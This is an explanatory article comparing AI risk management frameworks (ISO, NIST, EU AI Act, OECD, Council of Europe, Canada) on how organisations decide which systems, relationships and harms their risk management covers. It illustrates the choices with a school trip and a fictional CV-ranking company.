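# How organisations decide which AI risks to manage: setting their own policies or following law and international norms

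## What it means to scope AI risk, and who sets the terms

In AI risk management, an organisation finds out what harm its AI systems could cause and decides what to do about it. The organisation may train AI models, build a product on another company's model, or use a finished product, as a bank does when it buys software to screen loan applications. Governments, standards bodies and AI developers have published many frameworks to guide this work. Most of them describe a similar procedure, but they differ widely in how much they leave the organisation to decide.

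A self-set framework prescribes a process and leaves the organisation to choose what the process covers, how to judge a risk and how much risk to accept. In an anchored framework, law or internationally agreed norms fix some or all of those choices. The difference matters because the people making the choices are often not the people who would be harmed. For example, an employer that buys software to rank job applicants decides how many mistakes to accept, but applicants lose interviews because of those mistakes.

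### Four decisions

An organisation scoping AI risk has to decide which systems and activities to cover, which harms to count, how much risk to accept and what to deal with first. Organisations made the same kinds of decisions before AI existed, as a primary school does when it plans to take sixty children to a lake for the day.

The head teacher first has to decide which activities the safety plan covers. It should clearly cover the hours at the lake, but the coach journey is less clear because another firm owns the coach and employs the driver. The scope of an organisation's AI risk management is the set of systems, activities, business relationships and harms it covers. A developer that buys training data from a contractor has to decide whether that scope includes the contractor's work.

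To complete the scope, the head also has to decide which harms count. A child could drown or get badly sunburnt. These are adverse impacts, meaning harm to people, society or the environment. The school could also lose its deposit or end up in the local newspaper, which are losses to the organisation. A head who mainly wants to avoid complaints will write a different plan from one who mainly wants to protect the children, even though both plans would include drowning.

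With the scope settled, the head must decide how much risk to accept, and for that she needs a way to compare the harms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. This definition alone does not settle whether a small chance of a broken arm outweighs a near-certainty of sunburn. For this she needs risk criteria, which an organisation uses to judge how significant a risk is. She might grade each injury by whether it calls for a plaster, a doctor or an ambulance, and treat any injury that calls for an ambulance as significant, however unlikely it is. Another school with different criteria could assess the same lake and decide not to go.

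Once she has graded the risks, she can set her limit. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. The school accepts that children may graze their knees on a day out, but it does not accept them swimming unsupervised. A lifeguard makes drowning less likely but not impossible, and the risk that remains is called residual risk. The school compares this risk with its tolerance, but the children bear it. NIST similarly notes that residual risk from AI falls directly on users and affected communities, which is one reason to document it.

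Finally, the head has to prioritise, which means deciding which risks get attention and money first. She has one free afternoon and a small budget, so she books the lifeguard before she worries about the lunch boxes. NIST warns organisations against trying to eliminate risk entirely, because some failures will happen anyway and the attempt wastes scarce resources. It also advises them to safely stop developing or deploying a system when severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risk is present, until they can manage the risk.

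Scope determines which risks the later steps consider. If a head teacher leaves the coach journey out of the plan for a school trip, nobody assesses how serious a crash would be, decides whether the chance of one is tolerable, or weighs spending on brakes against spending on a lifeguard. An organisation can therefore look very cautious on paper by combining a low tolerance for risk with a narrow scope.

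Now suppose the education authority requires one adult for every eight children and forbids swimming without a lifeguard. The authority has made some of the decisions about how much risk to tolerate, and the head still makes the rest, including those about sunburn. Most real frameworks divide the decisions in a similar way.

### The main frameworks

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), better known as ISO 31000. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote it for any organisation facing any type of risk, not just AI risk. It is voluntary guidance that each organisation adapts to its own circumstances. By March 2026, ISO had a revision at the committee-draft stage.

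ISO/IEC 23894, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued in 2023, applies that guidance to AI. It keeps the clause structure of ISO 31000 and adds AI-specific advice where the general text is not enough. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, notes in a catalogue entry, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894)* (2026), that the standard also has annexes of common objectives and sources of risk. These are suggestions, and the organisation decides which apply.

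The same two standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. Adoption is voluntary, but outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets the requirements. The organisation still decides what the audited system covers and sets its own risk criteria.

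NIST wrote its framework at the direction of the US Congress and released it in January 2023. It is voluntary, applies to every sector, and groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST explicitly does not prescribe a risk tolerance. It advises organisations to follow any limits already set by law, regulation or professional rules, and to define a "reasonable" tolerance of their own where none exist. NIST is now revising the text. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

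A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first prominent one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Such a policy typically names a few grave dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and sets capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. These policies began as voluntary commitments. Each developer chooses which dangers and thresholds to include and can change them later.

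The EU AI Act, a regulation of 13 June 2024, is directly binding across the European Union. It bans some uses of AI and applies its main safety duties to listed categories of high-risk systems. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and some fall on the deployer, which uses it professionally. Separate rules for general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The legislators set the categories and the interests to protect, but left the provider to identify the risks of its own product and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable.

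The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and counted 21 signatories in June 2026. The convention is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, including at least three by member states of the Council. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still showed only one, by the EU. The convention lets each party choose how to cover private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, Ukraine has declared that it will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU has declared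 that it will use the AI Act.

Alongside the treaty, the Council of Europe's AI committee adopted HUDERIA on 28 November 2024. Public bodies and companies can use this method to assess risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which are the Council's own field. The Council describes it as stand-alone guidance without legal force. The assessment is adaptable, and in *HUDERIA* the Council promises further tools and scalable recommendations, called the HUDERIA Model.

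The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, last revised in 2023, are recommendations from governments to companies on responsible business conduct. In February 2026 the OECD applied them to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Due diligence here means the continuing process by which an enterprise identifies, prevents, reduces and accounts for adverse impacts, including those of its business partners. The guidance is for AI developers, suppliers of data, computing power and finance, and companies that use AI. It is voluntary, although governments have committed to promoting the underlying Guidelines. Each enterprise identifies its own priority risks, and the OECD cautions companies against treating the guidance as a blueprint for legal compliance.

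### Binding force and authorship

These frameworks differ in whether they bind an organisation and, separately, in who decides their content. Sorting them only by strictness would miss the second difference. A company can be free to ignore a text it had no part in writing, and it can be legally required to follow one it wrote itself.

The OECD guidance is an example of the former. Nobody can fine a company for disregarding it, but governments agreed its content internationally, and a company that claims to follow it cannot treat its suppliers as outside its responsibility. California's frontier AI law works the other way round. According to the bill digest published by CalMatters, it requires large developers to write, implement and publish their own frameworks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists civil penalties for violations.

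| | The organisation decides much of the content | Law or international agreement decides much of the content |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | OECD due diligence guidance |
| Binding | California's frontier AI law | EU AI Act |

The boundaries between the cells are not sharp. The EU AI Act belongs in the right-hand column because legislators chose the high-risk categories, though providers still use considerable judgement about their own products. The OECD guidance belongs there because the Guidelines name subjects an enterprise must consider, including human rights, labour relations, the environment, corruption and consumer interests. Within those subjects, the OECD took what it calls a "risk-agnostic" approach and drew up no definitive list of AI risks, so that the text would not become outdated. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that had lobbied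 for stronger wording, objected in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that this failure to identify the human and environmental risks is a serious gap. The objection seems strongest for a company that does not know where to look for risks, and is weaker for one that wants to leave out labour conditions altogether, because the Guidelines already rule that out.

A framework can also move from one row to the other. The OECD reports that lawmakers increasingly build due diligence expectations of this kind into legal requirements, and that business customers increasingly consider AI risk management when choosing suppliers. A small software firm may have little choice but to follow NIST's framework if its largest customer writes it into a contract. The Council of Europe convention fits neither row well for companies, since it will bind states and affect companies only through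 whatever measures those states adopt.

Control over a framework's content can change too. When the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation and climate change, organisations could still count those harms, because NIST's framework lets its users choose which harms to consider. But organisations that rely on the text to identify harms will no longer find them there. Such a deletion would matter more under an anchored framework, where it could end a duty to consider the harm.

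### A shared procedure

The frameworks are much closer on procedure. The OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* draws on ISO 31000, NIST's framework, the OECD's own due diligence guidance and other texts, and finds four steps in common. An organisation defines the scope, context and criteria, assesses the risks, then treats them by stopping, preventing or reducing the harm. It also governs the whole process by monitoring, documenting and consulting. A later OECD comparison, *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* (November 2023), concludes that all the frameworks it analyses follow a "similar and sometimes functionally equivalent" process, although some elements differ.

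In *OECD.AI work promoting interoperability of AI risk management frameworks* (July 2023), Celine Caira presented an early version of the mapping and reported that most of the differences between frameworks concerned the governing step. The OECD has since added that other frameworks deal less fully with consulting affected people and remedying harm. These are differences of procedure, and comparing steps will not reveal differences in what organisations consider at each step. Two companies can both define, assess, treat and govern risks properly while one considers only its own software and the other also considers the people who labelled its data.

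The glossary to the 2026 guidance is more useful for that kind of difference. There the OECD notes that the range of risks varies between frameworks, and that its own definition of risk is broader because it includes harm linked to a company through its business relationships. The process transfers fairly easily from one framework to another, but the scope and criteria often do not. The guidance includes crosswalks, tables that match the provisions of one framework to those of another, at the start of each due diligence step. A company can use them to avoid doing the same paperwork twice, but a matching step may not cover the same harms, and even a matching word may not have the same meaning. In the OECD's AI Principles, for example, deploying a system means making it available for use, whereas a deployer under the EU AI Act is the one using it.

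### An invented company

Perlach Software is a fictional company, though similar companies exist. It has 300 staff in Munich and sells CV-ranking software to employers in Germany, Texas and New York City. It also uses a large AI developer's general-purpose model to answer customers' questions.

Perlach trains no frontier models, so it has no frontier safety framework, though the supplier of its support model may well have one. Under the EU AI Act, Perlach is the provider of the ranking software, and the employers who use it are deployers. In the OECD's grouping, Perlach is a developer of the ranking software and a user of the support model.

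Its managers face the same decisions as the head teacher. They must decide whether their risk management covers the support model as well as the ranking software, and whether it covers the contractor that prepared the training CVs. They must decide whether wrongly ranking a qualified applicant low is a harm in itself, or only when an employer complains. They must set a limit on how far results may differ between men and women before they withdraw a version. And with one small team of engineers, they must choose between correcting the rankings and correcting a support tool that gives customers wrong answers about their invoices.

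If Perlach used NIST's framework and no law applied, the managers would answer all of this themselves. But EU legislators have already answered part of it. The AI Act lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, and a Munich company selling such software to German employers cannot remove it from that list.

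## Deciding which systems and business relationships are covered

An organisation cannot manage the risks of an AI system it does not know it has, so scoping starts with an inventory of the AI systems it builds, sells or uses. NIST places this inventory in its Govern function and advises organisations to allocate resources to it according to their risk priorities. The OECD wants developers to keep an up-to-date registry of the systems linked to them, and companies that only use AI to survey every use, from human resources and marketing to procurement. A company that asks only its engineers could miss a transcription tool bought by a sales assistant.

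The inventory should include more than product names. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied staff at a large multinational who had to classify AI systems under the EU AI Act. The staff answered more confidently when a system's purpose, functions and context of use were clear, and struggled with systems that did many things or had unfinished designs. The researchers recommend recording each system's inputs, outputs, purpose, users and human oversight. For Perlach Software, "ranks job applicants' CVs for recruiters, who choose whom to interview" would be a more useful entry than "Ranking Engine 4.2".

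The organisation must then decide which entries its risk management covers. ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework leave that decision to the organisation. EU legislators have settled much of it in law, and the Canadian government uses a scored questionnaire.

### Boundaries an organisation draws for itself

Clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to determine and document the boundaries of its AI management system. The organisation must consider its own circumstances and the requirements of customers, regulators and other interested parties. However, the standard does not list systems that must be included, and auditors check only what the organisation has included.

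The organisation also chooses its safeguards. Annex A of the standard contains 38 reference controls, such as assessing a system's effects on individuals and setting rules for suppliers. The organisation lists the controls it needs in a statement of applicability, where it also justifies leaving out the others. Two companies certified to the standard can therefore cover different kinds of product and use different safeguards.

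Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in November 2024. The announcement named four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to large AI models; Q Business, a workplace assistant; Textract, which extracts text from scanned documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. It did not list Rekognition, another Amazon service, which can compare and identify faces. The standard allows a company to start with some of its products and add others later. But a customer who knew only that Amazon had a certificate could easily have assumed it covered face recognition.

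Perlach could do the same on a smaller scale. It could seek certification for its support chatbot alone, leave out the CV-ranking software, and truthfully advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. An employer buying the ranking software would have to read the certificate's scope to discover that no auditor had looked at the product. The employer would also need the statement of applicability to find out which safeguards the auditor had considered.

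The Map function of the NIST framework deals with each system in more detail. An organisation documents the system's intended purposes, its likely users, the laws and norms that apply, and its possible effects on individuals, communities and the planet. It also maps risks from third-party data and software, which would include the CVs prepared by Perlach's contractor.

The crosswalk between the two frameworks can hide a difference in what "scope" means. NIST matches clause 4.3 to an item in the Map function on specifying a system's "targeted application scope". That item concerns what a particular system is for, while clause 4.3 concerns what the whole management system covers. Perlach could describe its chatbot's purpose perfectly without having decided whether its management system covers the ranking software.

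### Classification under the EU AI Act

A company cannot take a product out of the EU AI Act by narrowing the scope of its own risk management. It has to answer a series of questions about the product, and the Act sets the consequences of the answers. The fullest official explanation is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard considers them a strong indication of the Commission's likely approach.

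The company first asks whether it has an AI system. The Act defines one as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Perlach's ranking software meets the definition because it learned from past CVs which features to favour. A filter that uses a programmer's rule to reject applicants without a driving licence probably does not. Cases in between are harder to classify. In separate guidelines, the Commission excludes some systems because of their "limited capacity" to analyse patterns and adjust their output, but Schnitzer and colleagues point out that it doesn't define this phrase.

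The company also has to work out its role. Perlach is the provider of its ranking software, but a deployer can take on a provider's duties too. According to the European Commission, it can do so by putting its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer in Hamburg that bought a general office chatbot and set it up to score job applicants would have a provider's duties for that system.

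The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the chatbot's original supplier to share documentation, known limitations and technical access with the new provider, unless the supplier clearly specified that its system was not to become a high-risk one. If the supplier had specified this, the Hamburg employer would have to meet a provider's obligations for a chatbot it did not build, without a right to the supplier's documents.

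The Act bans some uses, so these need no further classification. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Ranking CVs is not on the list, but if Perlach added a feature that judged applicants' emotions from interview videos, that feature could well be banned.

#### The two routes to high-risk status

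One route to high-risk classification under Article 6 of the EU AI Act applies to products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and if the product must undergo a conformity assessment by a third party.

Companies found "safety component" hard to interpret, and legislators narrowed the definition in 2026. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only improves convenience or performance does not count unless its failure would be dangerous. For example, a program that stops lift doors closing on a passenger would count, but one that shortens waiting times probably would not. The European Union also moved machinery to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties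 do not apply directly, and the Commission is to write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules.

The other route is Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses listed within each area are high-risk. For example, the European Commission says the list can cover software that assesses an individual's creditworthiness, but not software that assesses a company's creditworthiness from its balance sheets. The list is exhaustive until the Commission amends it, so providers and national authorities cannot add a missing use that seems dangerous.

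The list covers Perlach's ranking software under employment, but not its support chatbot, because answering questions about invoices is not a listed use. Perlach would still have to tell customers that the chatbot is an AI system if that is not obvious.

Both routes depend heavily on the system's intended purpose, which the provider describes. The provider therefore has some influence over the result, since a narrower description may keep a system off the list. The European Commission tries to limit that influence by looking at the instructions, contracts, technical documents and sales material together. If these present a system as useful for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes the excluded use. Perlach's chatbot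 could therefore become high-risk with no change to its code if the sales team started promoting it as a way to compare applicants.

#### The exemption that providers assess themselves

A system on the Annex III list can still escape high-risk status under Article 6(3). The provider has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data.
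- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing the language of a finished document.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. A school might use such a system to check whether a teacher's marks depart from the teacher's usual pattern.
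- It performs a preparatory task, such as translating documents that a person will then assess.

A system that profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate them, cannot use the exemption even if it meets one of these conditions. This rules out Perlach's software, which evaluates applicants from their CVs. An interview-scheduling tool would have a better chance of qualifying. The law firm McCann FitzGerald concludes in its *Employment Spotlight* that the exemption is of limited use to employers, mainly covering logistical, informational or retrospective tools that do not shape outcomes.

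The European Commission says that human involvement does not change a system's purpose and so has no effect on whether Annex III covers it. On that view, Perlach could not escape coverage by arguing that recruiters always choose whom to interview. Human involvement may help show that a task is merely procedural or preparatory, but a provider cannot obtain the exemption simply by adding a human reviewer. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, similarly tells employers that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a decision, even when a person makes the final choice. In New York City, by contrast, employers have been able to exclude themselves from the city's hiring law by judging how far they rely on their software.

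Dividing the software into modules would not help Perlach either. A module that only turns CVs into tables might qualify for the exemption by itself, but the ranking uses its tables. The Commission assesses such combinations, including groups of AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, as a single system.

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before putting the system on the market, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty, but negotiators put it back, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. The final amendment shortened the registration form. Providers still have to state which condition they rely on, but they no longer have to briefly summarise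 their reasons or list the member states where they offer the system.

The European Union describes the shorter form as more proportionate and says it does not undermine protection. It saves providers some work, and authorities can still obtain the full assessment. But a journalist or rejected applicant who looks up an exempt system will see which condition the provider claims without learning why the provider believes it applies, so outsiders will find it harder to spot a weak claim and report it to an authority.

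The exemption gives some providers more room for judgement than Perlach has. For example, the maker of a tool that summarises applicants' cover letters can argue that the summaries are preparatory and do not evaluate anyone. The company has a financial interest in that conclusion, although legislators have postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027.

### How consistently people classify systems

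If providers classify their own systems, different companies could put the same kind of system in different categories. Early evidence of this difficulty came from *AI Act* (2023), a study by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business. The study examined 106 systems from a public library of examples, covering ten business functions such as purchasing and marketing. It assessed whether each system was AI, whether the Act applied to it, whether its use was prohibited and whether it was high-risk.

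| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |

The high-risk share could thus have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on how the unclear cases were classified. The European Commission had expected 5% to 15%. The uncertainty also varied between business functions. In human resources, appliedAI classified nine of the ten systems as high-risk and one as unclear. In accounting and finance, seven of the ten were unclear, while 13 of the 14 marketing and sales systems were low-risk.

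These figures are based on 2021 and 2022 drafts of the law and do not account for the Article 6(3) exemption. The appliedAI Institute, the organisation's research institute, adds in its *Risk Classification Database* entry that most of the systems come from industry and that thin descriptions contributed to the unclear results. Some of the doubts concerned the meaning of "safety component", which legislators have since redefined. Others concerned when a company acts "on behalf of" a public authority. The Commission has since explained in draft guidelines that this phrase covers private companies to which an authority outsources its work.

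The 40% figure is the share of systems that one project could not classify, not a rate of disagreement. The study raised the question of whether different people would agree but did not answer it. Uncertainty and disagreement can differ because a project can be certain about a system that another would classify differently, and two projects can be unsure about the same system.

Schnitzer and colleagues built a web tool based on the final Act that led users through the classification questions, with definitions, examples and links to the law. In the first phase, they watched 11 employees apply it to their own AI projects, including a chatbot for cybersecurity questions and a system to detect fights in video from trains. In the second phase, 67 employees used the tool on their own.

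Of those 67 people, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question that asked whether another EU product law covered the system and required a third-party assessment. Answering it required detailed knowledge of some 20 laws, and Schnitzer and colleagues judged that most practitioners could not reasonably be expected to have it. In the observed phase, several participants misread the questions on prohibited uses. They thought about how somebody might misuse their system instead of what it was for, which often led them to the wrong category.

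Support seems to help, though users do not always use it. Users in the second phase rated access to an expert as the most helpful form of support, but only about 9% clicked to see the expert's contact details. They opened definitions and examples much more often. In the first phase, only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident about using the tool to classify a system on their own.

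This study did not measure agreement either. The participants all worked for one company, each assessed a different system, and the researchers recorded difficulty more than accuracy. They mention earlier work by Hanif and colleagues, which gave early evidence that people without legal training could classify systems correctly using a decision tree, but it used a draft of the Act. A newer study, the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business Safe Bets*, used a language model to classify the riskiest product of each of 628 German AI startups to find out where the burden of regulation would fall.

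None of these studies gave several people at different companies the same descriptions and compared their answers, which would test agreement directly. Their results suggest that people would disagree most about product safety, which caused trouble in both the 2023 study and the newer one. Hiring software caused little trouble in the 2023 study, so two competent people would probably classify Perlach's ranking software the same way.

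### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions about people or to help officials make them. Before a department puts such a system into operation, it must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that classifies the system by adding up points, and publish the results.

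Most of the questions are multiple-choice, and each answer carries a fixed number of points. Points from the questions about risk form the raw impact score. For these, the department describes the kind of decision, the people affected, the data involved, how long any effects would last and how easily the department could reverse them. Points from the questions about safeguards, such as consulting outside experts, testing the data for bias and giving people a way to challenge a decision, form the mitigation score.

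If the mitigation score reaches at least 80% of its maximum, the department reduces the raw impact score by 15%. Otherwise the raw score stands. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level:

| Level | Final score | Expected effects of decisions | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system |
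| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and difficult to reverse | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person |

For example, if a department's system has a raw score of 54%, it is at level III. With enough safeguards, its score falls to 0.85 × 54, or about 46%. This moves it to level II, where the department may let it make final decisions without direct human involvement. A system with a raw score of 62% would fall only to about 53% and stay at level III. Safeguards can therefore lower the level of a system just above a boundary, but they cannot move a very risky system into the minor range.

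With this method, two departments that give the same answers will always get the same level, without a legal argument about whether a task is "preparatory". But officials still have to choose the answers, and they may disagree about how easily somebody could recover from a wrongly refused permit. The fixed points also depend on a judgement about how much each factor matters, so if they give one factor too little weight, every department will repeat the mistake.

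The directive does not apply to Perlach, which is a private company. If a federal department used Perlach's software to shortlist applicants, the department's answers about personal data and effects on livelihoods would raise the score, but the exact level would depend on its other answers. The support chatbot would not receive a level, because it makes no administrative decisions. Like the EU, Canada first uses a definition to decide which systems are in scope, then grades the ones that meet it.

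### Screening a long list of systems

A large organisation may have hundreds of AI systems, too many to study closely. The OECD suggests an escalation system, in which staff complete a short questionnaire for every new AI system and any system that shows signs of high risk gets an in-depth assessment. A company can screen its sales in a similar way, by setting criteria that flag risky customers or uses and investigating those sales before approving them.

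Unlike Canadian departments, a company following this advice writes its own questions and decides which answers trigger a closer look. The OECD provides a list of potentially high-risk uses, drawn mainly from the EU AI Act and a G7 code of conduct for advanced AI. The list includes CV-sorting software, mental health advice and companionship, the last two particularly for minors. Annex III of the EU AI Act does not list mental health advice or companionship, so a company that copied only the EU categories into its questionnaire would miss some uses that the OECD considers worth checking.

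The questionnaire has to be short enough for people to complete, but this means it can miss risks. If it contains no question about a harm, a system that causes that harm will look safe and nobody will examine it further. The OECD advises companies to review their scoping regularly and after significant changes, such as a new product or a move into another country. It also warns that two systems that are harmless separately may be dangerous together.

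Perlach's questionnaire, for example, would immediately escalate the ranking software but probably not the chatbot. Suppose the engineers later connect the two, so that recruiters can ask the chatbot why an applicant came 40th. The chatbot's explanation might now persuade a recruiter to reject someone, although neither system's inventory entry has changed much. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the connected systems would count as a single high-risk system if their joint outputs materially influenced the decision. Perlach would notice this only if it screened new connections as well as new systems.

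### Business partners

The inventory and the EU classification both start from AI systems. The OECD starts from harm and asks whether an enterprise causes it, contributes to it, or is directly linked to it through a business relationship. This brings suppliers and customers into scope even when the enterprise's own software works as it should.

An enterprise contributes to a harm if its activities combine with those of others to cause it, or if it leads, helps or encourages someone else to cause it. The contribution must be substantial. A direct link requires only that the harm be connected to the enterprise's products, services or operations through another organisation it does business with.

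In one of the OECD's scenarios, Company Y is developing an AI system to detect a form of skin cancer. It buys its training images from Company B, whose workers review and label thousands of pictures, some of them graphic. Many workers report that the job has damaged their mental health. Company B offers them no psychological support, has no system for engaging with them, and operates in a country where workers have little legal protection.

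Company B causes this harm, so it has to stop it and provide a remedy. Company Y is directly linked to the harm because it bought the images, but it neither causes nor contributes to it. Company Y should therefore use its leverage, or influence, over Company B to get it to prevent or reduce the harm. If Company Y had contributed, it would also be expected to end its contribution and help remedy its share of the damage. If it keeps buying from Company B and does nothing about the harm, its direct link may become a contribution over time.

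A classification based only on the AI system could easily miss these workers. The cancer detector might be accurate, secure and fair to patients even though the labellers were unwell. The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make written agreements with many of its suppliers, but the purpose of these agreements is to give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. An agreement about the format and quality of Company B's images could serve that purpose without mentioning the company's staff.

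Such a broad scope could become unmanageable, because a company that offers a general-purpose model may have thousands of customers and cannot investigate all of them. The OECD therefore advises such companies to start by identifying the general areas where harm is most significant. It also limits a company's responsibility to what the company could foresee. In another scenario, a company sells software for monitoring workers to a business that later uses it to find and dismiss union organisers. The seller contributes to the harm because it built the product without sufficient safeguards and sold it to a customer with a poor record. If a university obtains the same software for a study and then secretly monitors its own employees, the seller does not contribute, because it had no reason to expect this from the stated purpose or the customer.

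Perlach would have to ask similar questions about its customers and suppliers. If it sold the ranking software to an employer with a known record of discrimination and left out reasonable safeguards, it might contribute to any unfair rejections that followed. If the contractor that prepared its training CVs underpaid the people who labelled them, Perlach would be directly linked to that harm. It could ask for better pay as a condition of renewing the contract. If it kept renewing without raising the matter, it could eventually contribute to the harm itself.

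## Deciding which harms count

Suppose Perlach's software ranks a well-qualified engineer 140th out of 150 applicants because she spent three years at home with her children. The employer never opens her CV, she never learns why, and nobody complains. Whether Perlach has a risk to manage depends on how it defines "risk", and the main frameworks define the word differently.

### Three definitions of risk

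ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's own, and the effect can be good or bad. By this definition, a rival's possible bankruptcy is a risk for Perlach because it could bring in new customers.

Under this definition, the engineer's rejection matters if it affects something Perlach wants. A lawsuit would cost money, and a newspaper story would drive customers away. If Perlach had made fair ranking one of its objectives, the rejection would matter even without a complaint. ISO/IEC 23894, the AI version of the guidance, encourages companies to examine how AI interacts with existing patterns in society and so affects fairness, privacy, employment, the environment and human rights (iTeh Standards, *Information technology*, 2024). But the company still chooses its objectives, so one with purely commercial aims could apply the definition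 correctly and count only the harms that cost it money.

The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The OECD's glossary explains that this means harm to public interests and fundamental rights that EU law protects, and that it can be physical, psychological, societal or economic. The engineer's rejection counts as a harm because EU law protects her from sex discrimination, whether or not Perlach ever suffers for it. NIST's definition is similar but, like ISO's, includes good consequences as well as bad ones.

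The OECD defines risk as the likelihood of adverse impacts on people, the environment and society that an enterprise causes, contributes to or is directly linked to. This definition covers harm to the workers who labelled Perlach's training CVs, as well as environmental damage even when nobody's health suffers.

| | ISO 31000 | EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of risk | Effect of uncertainty on objectives | Probability of harm combined with its severity | Likelihood of adverse impacts, including through business partners |
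| The engineer's rejection, with no complaint | Counts if fair ranking is one of Perlach's objectives | Counts | Counts |
| A customer cancels because the software is slow | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| The contractor's labellers fall ill from overwork | Counts if it affects Perlach's objectives | Does not count, because the ranking software did not cause it | Counts |
| Training the software uses a lot of electricity | Counts if Perlach has an objective on cost or energy | Counts only if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights | Counts if it harms the environment |

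A note in ISO/IEC 23894 warns that the different definitions of risk often cause confusion. Perlach's finance director could call the ranking software low-risk because few applicants sue, while its lawyer called it high-risk because it can discriminate. Both would be using the word correctly, but under different definitions, so a risk register that combined their scores would be useless.

### Why the EU wanted its own standard

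Most companies will probably follow a harmonised standard rather than work directly from the wording of the AI Act. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that gives those who follow it a presumption of compliance once the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Providers are therefore likely to look for the harms described in the risk management standard.

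European bodies could have used the international standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these bodies can adopt an international standard in full, and in February 2024 they adopted ISO/IEC 23894 unchanged. But adoption as a European standard does not by itself bring the presumption of compliance. ISO/IEC 23894 also consists of guidance, and *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, rules out the presumption for documents that only give advice.

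In earlier work at the Joint Research Centre, Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023) found that the international standards under consideration partly covered the Act's requirements, and that standardisers had already planned European work on many of the gaps. In its later brief, the Centre argues that the problem is more basic, because international AI standards tend to protect the aims of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act exists to protect individuals. The standards also deal mainly with how a company runs itself, while the Act regulates particular products. The Centre considers some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 reusable but finds the standard's aims and approach out of line with the Act.

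Perlach's managers could run a well-organised process under ISO/IEC 42001 and still rate the engineer's rejection as minor, because rejected applicants rarely find out enough to sue. An auditor could find the process in order. But a provider following the Act would have to rate the same rejection by how it affects her.

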